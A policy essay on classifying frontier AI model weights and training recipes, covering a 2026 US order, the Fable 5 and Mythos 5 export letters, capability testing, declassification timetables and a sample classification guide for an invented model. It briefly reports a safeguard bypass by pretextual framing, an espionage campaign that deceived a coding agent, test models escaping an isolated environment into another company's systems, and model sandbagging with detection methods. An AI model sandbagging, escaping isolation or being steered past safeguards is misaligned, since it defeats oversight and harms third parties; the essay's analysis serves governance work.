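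4. Design a voluntary framework. Developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and help to choose those partners.

A final clause says that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model.

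The order classifies a benchmarking process, not models or weights, and a covered frontier model remains the developer's property. Under Section 2, CISA is to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models, where appropriate, to defend themselves. A secrecy law that used the order's "covered frontier model" category to decide what to classify would keep these models from those institutions.

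A drafter reusing section 3 would also have to specify who decides whether to designate a particular model. The NSA Director's "determination" most naturally refers to choosing the threshold, but it could also include each designation. The part about developers' questions mentions only "the Federal Government". This ambiguity matters little in a voluntary program, but under a secrecy law, whoever makes the designation could make a commercial file a state secret.

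The Congressional Research Service points out that the order also does not define its main term, "covered frontier model", and that the program could have gaps if developers decline to join, the criteria are narrow or the review is too short. The order creates no enforceable rights, so a developer that disagrees with a designation can't sue under it. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that the order rests on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft and has to consider comments.

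### The August framework and later announcements

The government finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to Constantin, so they knew more about the rules than their smaller competitors did. The order had classified only the benchmarking process, but officials decided to classify the thresholds too.

Most other details come from leaks. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) retells an Axios report based on three unnamed sources. By this account, the framework covers closed models, exempts open-source ones, and allows company employees only limited use of the new model during the 30-day review. The Blaze also calls the framework classified, which Constantin contradicts, so its other details deserve some caution. The NSA evidently wants broader access. *NSA wants access to ‘all’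 AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in late August that the agency had a key role in the program, but that its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. In October, Conner listed as another open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

If the exemption for open-source models is real, it makes some sense for secrecy, since nobody can keep a downloadable file secret, but less sense for testing. Officials can test an open model before its weights are public, and they could also ask an American developer to delay the release. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release the full weights by 27 July. British and American government evaluators published an assessment of the model on 23 July. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi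 K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 1 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 or 7 for the strongest closed models.

Officials issued several further documents between October and early December, but none of them, as reported, publishes the threshold or makes a model secret:

- The Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Trump announced on 4 October, commissioned a study of risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The Force is also considering mandatory incident reports, as MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* explains. Its chair, Jay Clayton, warned that people can misuse open-source models once they are released (Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*).
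- In October the NSA, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.
- On 3 December the companies that had signed the White House accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, CNA reported. The controls are to cover biology as well as cybersecurity, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*.

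### The letters on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In a well-documented case that same summer, the Commerce Department designated a model by letter. It used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, in which its Bureau of Industry and Security tells one exporter that a particular product now needs a license. Mondaq notes that the department had sent such letters to the chip company Nvidia before. The letter was an export control, but it shows how officials single out a model when they have no published test.

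- **12 June:** The letter restricting foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. in Washington. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, and it disabled both models for everyone.
- **26 June:** A second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos.
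- **30 June:** The department lifted the controls.
- **1 July:** Anthropic restored Fable worldwide, nineteen days after the shutdown. Mythos stayed limited to approved US organizations.

The reported trigger was a discovery by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable do cybersecurity work that its safeguards were supposed to block. Anthropic said that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws, that it had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Less is known about the government's side because it published no evidence.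 According to the Atlantic Council, an unnamed White House official told Politico that the government had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate before turning to export controls.

If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, a capability test on these tasks would have covered both companies' models or neither, but the letter covered only Anthropic's. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers.

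The final line depended little on what the weights could do. Fable is essentially Mythos with extra safeguards, so the two should perform similarly when tested with the safeguards off. Yet by July Fable was available worldwide and Mythos was not. That line is reasonable for a service, because the safeguards determine what a customer can get from it, but it would be a poor one for classified weights, because someone who stole Fable's weights could try to remove the safeguards and end up with something close to Mythos.

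The government also withdrew the restriction through a private bargain. The Atlantic Council reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate on future models and report malicious activity. The next developer can't tell from this which promises mattered, or which test result would have brought the models back sooner.

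Other companies evidently noticed. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such requests amount to licensing, because a company that has seen Anthropic's models become unavailable can hardly refuse. Both events came before the framework was due, so the classified threshold can't explain either.

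### What a test can miss

Capability tests are a more principled basis for designation than a private letter, but their results depend on how testers run them. Suppose a law made a model's weights secret if it completed The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's 32-step range, in at least 5 of 10 attempts. The later version of Mythos Preview, with 6 successes, would have been covered, while the April version, with 3, would not. But the difference between them could be due to chance. A model with a 45% chance of success on each attempt would reach the threshold in about half of all such tests.

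More attempts help. If testers ran the same model 100 times and required 50 successes, it would pass about 18% of the time. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a figure from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre of about £65 for a full attempt at one simulated attack, so 100 attempts would cost about £6,500, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. Longer attempts cost more, but they can also raise a model's score. The law would therefore have to fix the number of attempts, the token budget and the tools the model could use. It should also require testers to switch off the safeguards, since the law protects the weights themselves.

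Testing models this hard is itself dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had obtained credentials, found an unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The models had been running with reduced safeguards in an environment OpenAI had believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who disabled the safeguards and didn't isolate the environment well enough. A government that required every large developer to run such tests would need to be much more careful about where they took place.

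A model might also sandbag, meaning it does worse than it could because something in the task reveals that it is a test. To check for this, testers can train the model further on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps, or compare it with earlier checkpoints, where a sudden drop in a later version would be suspicious. These methods can expose a hidden ability, but they can't prove that there isn't one.

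The developer may want a low score as well, because under a secrecy law a high one would bring security clearances, locked buildings and perhaps the loss of a product. A company could submit a model before training it on cybersecurity and add that training after the review. The law could require a new test after any substantial training, although someone would have to define "substantial".

Outsiders can also draw out abilities that a model's developer never tested. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organizations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators had built software around a commercial coding agent and falsely presented the work to the model as defensive. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Analysts found the tools unsophisticated and mostly open source, and thought the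 novelty was in how the attackers combined them. The weights had not changed, so a test of the model with weaker tools could have missed these abilities.

An accurate test can still come too late, because dozens of employees may have used the model before anyone tests it, and the company may already hold dangerous findings. On 2 December three federal offices confirmed that US developers had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", which the administration now uses in place of "AI".) The companies' staff knew of these discoveries before officials could decide how to treat them. The offices did not name the affected systems and saw no immediate and widespread threat.

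Testing during training would reduce the delay. The June order already allows this, because developers can ask about models "under development". A company could submit a checkpoint halfway through a run, and officials could warn the company that the finished model would probably be covered.

The benchmark in the June order tests only cyber capabilities, so it would miss a model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens. Tests for biology and other harms, which the task force's study might suggest, could catch such a model, but each added test would also add false alarms. If each of five independent tests wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, about 23% of harmless models will fail at least one. Officials could require a second test to confirm each alarm, which would clear most of these models.

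A model's ability to do AI research is harder to test for. A model that speeds up the development of the next one could matter more to national security than one that finds software flaws, but its developer built it partly for that purpose. Any test sensitive enough to detect this ability would probably flag every leading company's best model.

### Thresholds that developers cannot see

Officials have reasons to keep a threshold secret. Publishing it would reveal how much capability the government considers dangerous, and developers could then stop just below it. But under a born-secret law, a secret threshold would be intolerable, because a company could hold a state secret without any way of finding out, and its engineers could break the law by sending an ordinary email.

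De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may review powerful models before release but objects that the criteria are hidden. She points to export controls, for which the government spent decades publishing limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A company could tell from the length of its key whether it needed a license. For AI, she proposes a public screen based on compute or capability, backed by classified tests.

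A capability is harder to determine than a key length, so the screen would have to be a test that developers can run themselves. It could use a public cyber range and a low pass mark, for example one success in ten attempts. Developers whose models passed would know they had to contact the government, but not how far above the pass mark the secret threshold lay.

The government could then notify the developer confidentially, in a letter stating that a named model was covered from a certain date. If the weights became classified only through this letter, nobody could break the law by misjudging a threshold they had never seen. The letter should be unclassified, even if the reasons for it are classified, because many small developers have no one with the clearance to read a classified letter.

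Telling a developer whether its model crosses the threshold leaks some information about where the threshold is. A developer that could submit unlimited checkpoints could look for the point where the answer changed from no to yes. If it could estimate its own scores, five well-chosen submissions could narrow the threshold to a range of about three points on a scale of 0 to 100. Officials could prevent this by limiting the number of submissions. They can do less about customers, who will notice when a company suddenly offers its new model only to a few approved partners. OpenAI publicly explained why it limited the release of GPT-5.6.

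### Comparing the triggers

| | Compute threshold | Capability test | Designation by an official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | High, because a developer can calculate it before training | Moderate with a public test, low with a secret threshold | Low without published criteria |
| Accuracy | Poor for small or specialized models | Good for the harms it tests, if testers try hard enough | Depends on what the official knows |
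| Speed | Can apply before training | Days or weeks after there is a model to test | Hours, once the official knows of the model |
| Openness to abuse | Companies can train just below the line | Officials can choose the tests, and companies can hold back | Officials can favor or punish a company |

Designation can take effect quickly but still come late and be slow to reverse. Commerce shut down Fable within hours, but the letter came after the public had already used the model, even though Anthropic had given the government a preview before release. Lifting the restriction took more than two weeks. An official who acts quickly on weak evidence can do a lot of damage before anyone corrects the mistake.

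It is also the easiest of the three to abuse. The Center for American Progress describes how a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election. These examples are hypothetical, and the center is a critic of this administration, but it accepts that another administration might have taken the same action against Mythos for good reasons. Without published criteria, outsiders would have trouble telling abuse from a justified decision. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* similarly criticizes decisions made behind closed doors in response to reports that nobody else can read.

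Executive Order 13526 forbids officials from classifying information to restrain competition, but it gives companies no way to enforce that in court. A designation statute could require written reasons, a deadline and notice to Congress, and allow review by a judge who can read the classified evidence. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The same caution seems sensible for a rule that bans sharing weights altogether.

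Another option is to define coverage by company instead of by model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that frontier AI laws apply to large developers instead of particular models or uses. The proposal isn't about secrecy, but under a similar approach to classification, a large company could arrange clearances and secure buildings years in advance. This approach wouldn't determine which of the company's files were secret, so a developer with fifty models would still need a test to identify the dangerous ones.

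The triggers work better in sequence than alone. Crossing a public compute threshold could start the provisional secrecy described above. Officials could then use the 30 days in the June order to test the model under conditions set in advance. A named official would have to confirm the secrecy in writing, and the developer could appeal.

A hypothetical example shows the effect of filtering models by compute before testing them. Suppose developers train 2,000 models in a year, and 100 exceed the compute threshold. Ten of those 100 are dangerous, as are 2 of the other 1,900. A test correctly flags 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Testing all 2,000 would catch about 11 dangerous models and wrongly flag about 99 harmless ones. Testing only the 100 above the threshold would catch 9 and wrongly flag 4 or 5.

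The filter avoids about 95 false alarms but misses both small dangerous models, which are likely to be specialized systems, such as a biology model trained by a university laboratory. An official could designate such a model directly, with the same written reasons and right of appeal, but someone would first have to tell the official that it existed.

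## Ending secrecy when others catch up

A drafter who decides when a model's information becomes secret also has to decide when the secrecy ends. Otherwise, weights that an official classified in 2027 could still need cleared staff and guarded buildings in 2040, when anyone might be able to run a better model on a laptop. The company couldn't sell the old model and academics couldn't study it, even though no rival would want it.

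Declassifying a private file makes it ordinary commercial property again, which the company can sell, release or keep as a trade secret.

### The general and nuclear timetables

The general US system relies on dates. Under Executive Order 13526, the official who classifies something must set a date or event for its declassification. The default is ten years, and the official can choose up to 25 if that is too short, but the order forbids indefinite classification. Records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically at the end of the year in which they turn 25, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. Agency heads can exempt some kinds of information, such as anything that would help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Most exempted records lose their classification by 50 years and nearly all the rest by 75, unless a government panel approves a longer exemption.

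These dates are outer limits, because officials must declassify information as soon as it no longer meets the tests for classification. But someone has to notice when that happens. A document that draws on several classified sources takes the longest classification period among them, so a report that combined a one-year training secret with a 25-year finding about pathogens would stay classified for 25 years.

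Restricted Data has no such dates, and documents that contain it are never declassified automatically. The U.S. Code's *Control of Information* requires continuous review and the release of whatever the government can publish without undue risk. In practice, the Department of Energy reviews its classification guides at least once every five years. Anyone may propose a release, but the rule on proposals sets no deadline for the department to decide.

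Officials have long disagreed about fixed dates for declassification. *Declassifying Classified Information*, a chapter written in the 1990s, explains that a 1982 executive order dropped compulsory dates because the sensitivity of most secrets depends on unpredictable events and doesn't fall at a fixed rate. This is true of AI too, since one published paper can end a method's value as a secret overnight. But if the law sets no date, information stays secret until officials act. The current order, which uses a date as a backstop, therefore seems better for AI, although its periods are much too long.

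### How far open models lag

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025.

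The lag depends on the skill. Britain's AI Security Institute put two leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index in October, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. A rule that used the general average lag to decide when to release a model with dangerous hacking skills could therefore release it two or three months too early.

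The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's average, the true lag would be closer to eight months than four. The newsletter Interconnects criticizes standardized comparisons for running models in a simple setup with a fixed budget of tokens, rather than in the coding tools that developers train them to use. Two models with equal scores in the simple setup might perform quite differently when used by an attacker.

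All these figures also come from a market in which companies sell their best models. Open developers can study those models, copy their features and distill their answers. They couldn't do this with a model that a government kept secret from the start, so they might take longer to match it.

### Four exits

Suppose an official classifies a model's weights on 1 January, and an equally capable open-weight model appears four months later. If the law requires a review every 12 months, the weights can stay classified for another eight months, although anyone can download an equivalent. If the open-weight model appears after seven months instead, the weights can stay classified for another five. In the four-month case, the five-year review used for nuclear guides could leave the weights classified for another four years and eight months, and the ten-year default could leave them classified for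 another nine years and eight months.

The table compares four ways of ending the secrecy in the four-month case. The periods are illustrative.

| Exit | What ends the secrecy | Delay after the public equivalent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | 12 months pass | 8 months | Takes no account of what rivals can do |
| Periodic review | An official decides at the 12-month review | 8 months, or longer if the official hesitates | Needs staff, who risk blame for a bad release but rarely for a late one |
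| Release on equivalence | An official has 30 days to check a public equivalent | 1 month | Needs an agreed test of equivalence |
| Moving threshold | The best public model comes within a stated margin | None | One misleading score can release many models at once |

More frequent reviews would shorten the delay but take much more work. An agency with 500 secret items would make 500 decisions a year under annual review and 6,000 under monthly review.

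The existing order already lets an official tie the end of secrecy to an event instead of a date, so the event could be others catching up. For example, secrecy could end when an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview's April success rate on The Last Ones, in a test with more attempts. Kimi K3 had a lower success rate in July, so it would not have met this condition.

A moving threshold changes the rule for every model at once. Suppose the law covers only models that score more than 4 points above the best open-weight model. A model that starts 8 points ahead is no longer covered once open models have gained 4 points, before they have caught up. The margin reflects a judgment that protecting a small lead isn't worth the drawbacks of secrecy. The rescinded export entry 4E091 had a similar adjustment for open models, although it compared operations instead of scores.

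The June 2026 order on frontier models may work in a related way. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that former White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the order's voluntary framework is meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not for small updates. This is Sacks's description, not the text of the order. Copying this test into a secrecy law would be risky, because a new model might be only slightly better than another closed model but still far ahead of anything the public can download. A threshold for ending secrecy should therefore change only as publicly downloadable models improve.

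A drafter could combine these ways of ending secrecy. Secrecy would end after 12 months unless a named official renewed it in writing, and anyone could ask for an earlier release by pointing to a public equivalent. Secrecy would then lapse even if officials neglected to review it, and the agency would not have to monitor every new model itself because outsiders could report equivalents.

### Equal scores and unequal information

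An open model with the same score as a secret one makes the secret weights much less valuable, but it may reveal nothing about how the company trained them, so the training recipe can keep its value. Suppose a secret recipe lets a company reach a given score with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, while an open developer needs 9 × 10²⁵. If the company spends 9 × 10²⁵ operations on its next model and the recipe works equally well at that scale, the open developer will need 2.7 × 10²⁶ to match it.

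If someone publishes a model's recipe, rivals still need chips, data and perhaps months of training to build an equivalent model. Until then, the weights may deserve protection even though the recipe no longer does. Weights can also contain secrets that a general capability score doesn't measure, such as weapons data used in fine-tuning.

Each kind of information therefore needs its own rule for ending secrecy. Officials could declassify weights when a public model is equally capable of the harm that justified the secrecy, and recipes when someone publishes the method. When setting the first date, an official can estimate each insight's shelf life, an idea from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

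### Independent discovery

After the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, a general account of the bomb project. According to *Declassifying Classified Information*, the report could include information only if competent scientists already knew it or could work it out from what they knew. The information also had to either have no real bearing on making bombs or be something that a group of 15 scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

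This last test would suit AI recipes quite well, because it measures how much work a rival would need to do to find the method without access to the secret. An AI version would specify the number of researchers, the computing budget and the time. Officials could try it out by giving the problem to a cleared team that had never seen the secret method.

When several groups are looking for the same method, a secret may not last long even if each group is unlikely to succeed soon. If *n* laboratories each have a probability *q* of finding it in any month, and their chances are independent, the probability that nobody has found it after *t* months is

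(1 − *q*)ⁿᵗ

If each of five laboratories has a 5% chance *q* of finding the method in any month, the chance that none has found it is 36% after four months and 5% after a year. Real laboratories read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so their chances aren't independent, and an official could only guess at *q*. The formula still shows why a ten-year period would be hard to justify for a method that many people are looking for.

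If a foreign laboratory finds the method and publishes it, officials have a clear reason to end the secrecy. But if a foreign government keeps the discovery secret, US officials may know of it only through spies. Releasing the American version could then expose those spies, and would give the method to terrorists and other countries that lack it. A drafter should therefore distinguish information that one rival has from information that anyone can get.

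Discovery by a second US company is harder to deal with. Executive Order 13526 doesn't cover the company's private work, but under a born-secret statute the company would already hold a state secret without knowing it, and a government warning would reveal that someone else had found the method. Because the company found the method without stealing it, its success is evidence that foreign groups could do the same. The law could require officials to justify the secrecy again each time they learn of an independent discovery.

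If they renew it, the second company loses the chance to publish. US physicists reduced a similar loss in 1940. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a committee chaired by Gregory Breit circulated sensitive papers on nuclear fission to a limited number of researchers, on the understanding that journals would eventually publish them with their original dates, so the authors would still get credit for being first. AI researchers might accept a similar arrangement with a delay of months, but probably not ten years.

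### Leaks and confirmation

Under both the US executive order and the nuclear rule, unauthorized disclosure doesn't automatically declassify information. But under the nuclear rule, the Department of Energy will consider declassifying what leaked if the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough.

Governments have good reasons to keep leaked information classified. If a leak ended classification, any employee could overrule the government by posting a file online. The leak may also be incomplete, wrong or little noticed, and an official release would complete it, correct it or draw attention to it.

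The argument for release is that continued secrecy mainly restricts people who obey the law. If a classified weight file leaked and thousands of people downloaded it, criminals would use it while hospitals, universities and uncleared security companies hesitated to study it. Cleared engineers couldn't discuss the file with outsiders who already had it. *Declassifying Classified Information* describes information that remains officially classified after classification has stopped having any effect, and reports that officials can be slow to recognize this.

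Officials would also have to decide whether to confirm that a published method matches a secret one. Under a Department of Energy rule, people with access to Restricted Data may not confirm or add to published material that they think is secret. The rule's stated reason is that a comment can do more damage than the publication, because it confirms the information's location, classification or accuracy.

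That reasoning is persuasive for recipes. Suppose researchers publish 200 training techniques in a year, and five match secret methods at a leading laboratory. A rival would have to run expensive experiments to learn which ones work on large models. If officials identified the five, the rival could skip most of those experiments. Silence protects much less when weights leak, because a rival can run the model and see how good it is.

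But silence would also slow down cleared researchers. Under the nuclear rule, a person with access who uses possibly secret material from the open literature in a new document must have that document reviewed. Cleared researchers at an AI company might read such material every week, and they would have to wait for reviewers before building on it, while foreign competitors could use it at once.

The law could let everyone, including cleared staff, use and discuss published material as published, but forbid cleared staff to say whether it matched a secret or to add details from one. When officials later declassified a published method, they could release it in a batch with others and not name the publication that prompted the decision. For leaked weights, the law could require a written decision within a short period, such as 30 days, that either releases the file or justifies keeping it secret.

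### Restoring secrecy

Restoring secrecy can mean giving stricter protection to information that is still classified, or making public information secret again. The nuclear category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is classified despite its name, is an example of the first. It consists mainly of information about the military use of nuclear weapons. Officials moved this information out of Restricted Data so that the armed forces could handle it more like other defense secrets.

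Officials couldn't move the information back until Congress changed the law. Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked Congress for that power on 4 August 2011, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”*. He wrote that the category contained sensitive weapon design information that needed stricter protection. A department official had earlier given examples, including the parts of a weapon that arm it and control its use.

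The House approved the change in its 2012 defense bill, and a Senate committee included it too. Aftergood (2012), in *Congress Will Allow Energy Dept to Reclassify Nuke Info*, expected it to have a negligible immediate effect on the public, which could see neither category. Under the U.S. Code, the Energy and Defense departments can now restore weapon design information to Restricted Data if they agree that the need to move it out has ended or diminished, that it fits better in the stricter category, and that restoring it serves national security.

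An AI law could safely include a similar power. Officials might first give a new training method light protection so that several agencies could use it, then tighten the protection after learning how valuable the method was. If they couldn't tighten it later, they would have a reason to start with the strictest category every time.

Making public information secret again is much harder. Under Executive Order 13526, once the government has properly declassified and released information, the agency head must personally approve any reclassification in writing, document by document, as necessary to prevent significant and demonstrable damage. The government must also be able to reasonably recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. It might be able to recover a paper report from three libraries, but recovering a popular open-weight model is practically impossible because, as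 Khawam points out, developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

An agency can declassify a subject and still control some later discoveries in it. The Department of Energy can classify new information in a subject it has declassified, unless that information is already widespread in the open literature. An AI agency could likewise release the general method of reinforcement learning for reasoning and later protect an unpublished improvement. But it would have to make this clear when it released the method, or researchers might take the release as permission to publish whatever they found next.

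## A sample classification guide tested on hard cases

A law can let officials classify model weights or training methods, but engineers still have to know how to mark a particular file. Because engineers would do nearly all the marking at an AI company, the classification guide they follow would largely determine what was secret in practice.

### The format of an official guide

The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) is the manual for military agencies. The National Archives' *Developing and Using Security Classification Guides* (2018) is a handbook for the whole executive branch. In both, a guide's title gives its topic, and a table lists the facts it covers, with these columns:

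1. **Element of information:** the exact fact, such as the speed of an aircraft
2. **Classification level**
3. **Reason:** one of the eight subject categories in Executive Order 13526
4. **Declassification date or event**
5. **Dissemination controls:** for example, a ban on sharing with foreign nationals
6. **Controlled unclassified information:** a label for material that is not classified but still needs protection, such as personnel records
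7. **Remarks**

The National Archives teaches the format with an invented guide to "Project Three Little Pigs". The existence of the pigs and the wolf is unclassified, the building material of the houses is Secret for 10 years, and the entry points are Top Secret for 25 years. Trainees use the guide to mark each paragraph of the story. The paragraph in which the wolf climbs down the chimney is Top Secret, which makes the whole document Top Secret. The answer key seems to contain a mistake even though the guide has only seven rows. It marks the project's name Secret, but the guide lists the name as unclassified.

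The Department of Defense bans ranges such as "Unclassified to Secret" because the reader can't tell which level to use. If an extra detail raises the level, that detail needs its own row. If secrecy ends with an event, outsiders must be able to verify that the event has happened, and the row must also give the latest date on which the secrecy can end.

The manual requires three short statements under each classified row, though the National Archives treats them as optional. "Value" explains why the fact needs protection, "Damage" describes what disclosure would do, and "Unclassified" explains how to discuss the subject without revealing the fact.

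Military classification guides are not public, even when every row is unclassified, because the rows together may reveal too much. A university researcher therefore can't look up whether a guide covers her work.

### A guide for an invented model

Suppose a US company has trained but not yet released a model called Larch. Larch is a mixture of experts (only part of the network processes each word) with 1.05 trillion parameters, and its training took 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. In a government test, it completed a simulated attack on a company network in 60 of 100 attempts. It also found a previously unknown flaw in software that hospitals use.

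Larch is private property, so the guide needs a legal basis for classifying it. Executive Order 13526 doesn't define government "control", but the National Archives explains it as an agency's authority to regulate access to information. A contractor or inventor can agree to give an agency that authority and still own the information. In this example, Larch's developer has signed such an agreement.

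The reasons in the table below come from the questions about damage, secrecy and cost that a drafter has to ask about any AI information. Where reasonable drafters would differ, the table gives two alternative entries, A and B, and a real guide would have to choose one.

**Author's example: a classification guide for Larch. No agency has issued it.**

| Row | Exact fact | Level | Reason | Release condition |
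|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Final weights | A: Secret. B: Top Secret | A thief could run Larch at once. Few people need to copy the file. Clearances would slow the staff who run it. | A downloadable model completes the test attack in at least 50 of 100 attempts, or 12 months pass without a written renewal |
| 2 | Copy compressed to 4 bits per weight | Same as row 1 | It works nearly as well and is a quarter of the size, so it is easier to steal. | With row 1 |
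| 3 | Architecture family: Larch is a mixture of experts | Unclassified | The design is public, and everyone on the project knows it. | None needed |
| 4 | Exact layer sizes | A: Unclassified. B: Confidential | A: Rivals can find workable sizes themselves, and many engineers know these. B: Knowing them saves a rival some experiments. | B: With row 1, because the weights reveal them |
| 5 | Training trick: how the developer chooses which problems to repeat in reinforcement learning | Secret | It cuts that stage's compute by 40%. Few people know it, though it fits in a paragraph. Academics lose a useful method. | Someone without access publishes it in enough detail to repeat, or 6 months pass |
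| 6 | Full training pipeline: the complete code and settings | Secret | A rival state could train its own successors to Larch. The code is large, and few people need all of it. Public components stay unclassified. | 12 months pass without a written renewal |
| 7 | Exact proportions of the data mixture | Confidential | They save a rival experiments, mainly if it has similar data. They are easy to remember. The main sources stay unclassified so the developer can publish a summary. | 12 months pass |
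| 8 | Filtering list: 4,000 papers on pathogens, removed from the training data | Secret | It is a reading list for a weapons maker. Only a few specialists have it. Other developers can't use it, so the general categories stay unclassified. | 10 years pass, with a review every year |
| 9 | Overall score on the government's cyber test | A: Unclassified. B: Secret | A: Defenders need the warning. B: It would tell spies that an unreleased model is worth stealing. | B: Larch's public launch, or 60 days after the test |
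| 10a | Description of the flaw in the hospital software | Controlled unclassified | The supplier needs it the same day and may have no cleared staff. | 30 days after the supplier issues a fix, or 1 year |
| 10b | Working attack on that flaw | Secret | Anyone could copy it. Only the testers have it. The supplier can usually fix the flaw without it. | With row 10a |
| 11 | Total training compute | A: Unclassified. B: Confidential in any document that also gives the score | A: Outsiders can estimate it from chips and electricity. B: Compute and score together show how efficient the training was. | B: Larch's public launch, or 6 months |
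| 12 | The fact that Larch exists | A: Unclassified. B: Secret | A: Hundreds of employees know, and Congress can't ask about a model it hasn't heard of. B: Spies would look for it. | B: Larch's public launch, or 6 months |

In the official format, the reason column would also list a category from the order for each classified entry, and it would be blank for unclassified entries such as row 3. The category would be scientific and technological matters for rows 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7 and for entry B in rows 4, 11 and 12. It would be the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems for row 10b and entry B in row 9, and weapons of mass destruction for row 8.

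The choice between Secret and Top Secret in row 1 is partly subjective. The U.S. Army's *Standardized Methodology for Making Classification Decisions* describes the damage descriptions behind the three levels that way. In the Department of Defense's examples, Secret suits "significant" technological developments, and Top Secret suits state-of-the-art ones that are vital to national security. A frontier model could fit either description. Secret seems better for Larch, because Top Secret would require stricter clearances for the same engineers and the drafter can't identify any additional damage it would prevent.

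Row 3 follows a military rule about hardware. Officials can't classify an ordinary commercial component just because it is essential to a classified system, although its use in that system may reveal a secret. Likewise, using a published design in Larch doesn't make the design secret.

The Department of Defense manual's questions about how much sooner a developer could have reached its goal with the details in hand, and how long secrecy can protect that lead, are helpful for row 5. Larch's reinforcement learning took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and without the trick it would have taken about 8.3 × 10²⁵. At the price estimated earlier for 10²⁶ operations, the trick saves about $46 million. Disclosing it would be a commercial loss, so an official would still have to argue that a particular rival is short of chips and would finish a dangerous model sooner. The six-month limit is a guess at how long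 other researchers would take to find the trick.

Entry B in row 11 classifies a compilation. The manual warns officials against doing this merely because a document collects a lot of information, but compute and score together reveal something new if other developers need far more compute for the same score. Even then, a rival would learn only that a better method exists, so entry A is probably more sensible.

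Row 12, on Larch's existence, affects all the others. Governments have hidden the existence of projects before. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, the US wartime office for uranium research dropped the word "uranium" from its name for security reasons and became Section S-1. If Larch's existence were Secret, row 3 would be almost useless, because an engineer couldn't say that Larch was a mixture of experts without revealing that it existed. Entry B therefore makes sense only for a short period or a very small team.

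A complete official entry is longer than a row in the table. This is entry B of row 9 in full:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Element | Larch's overall score on the government's cyber test |
| Level | Secret |
| Reason | Vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems |
| Declassify on | Larch's public launch or 60 days after the test, whichever is sooner |
| Dissemination controls | None |
| Controlled unclassified information | Not applicable |
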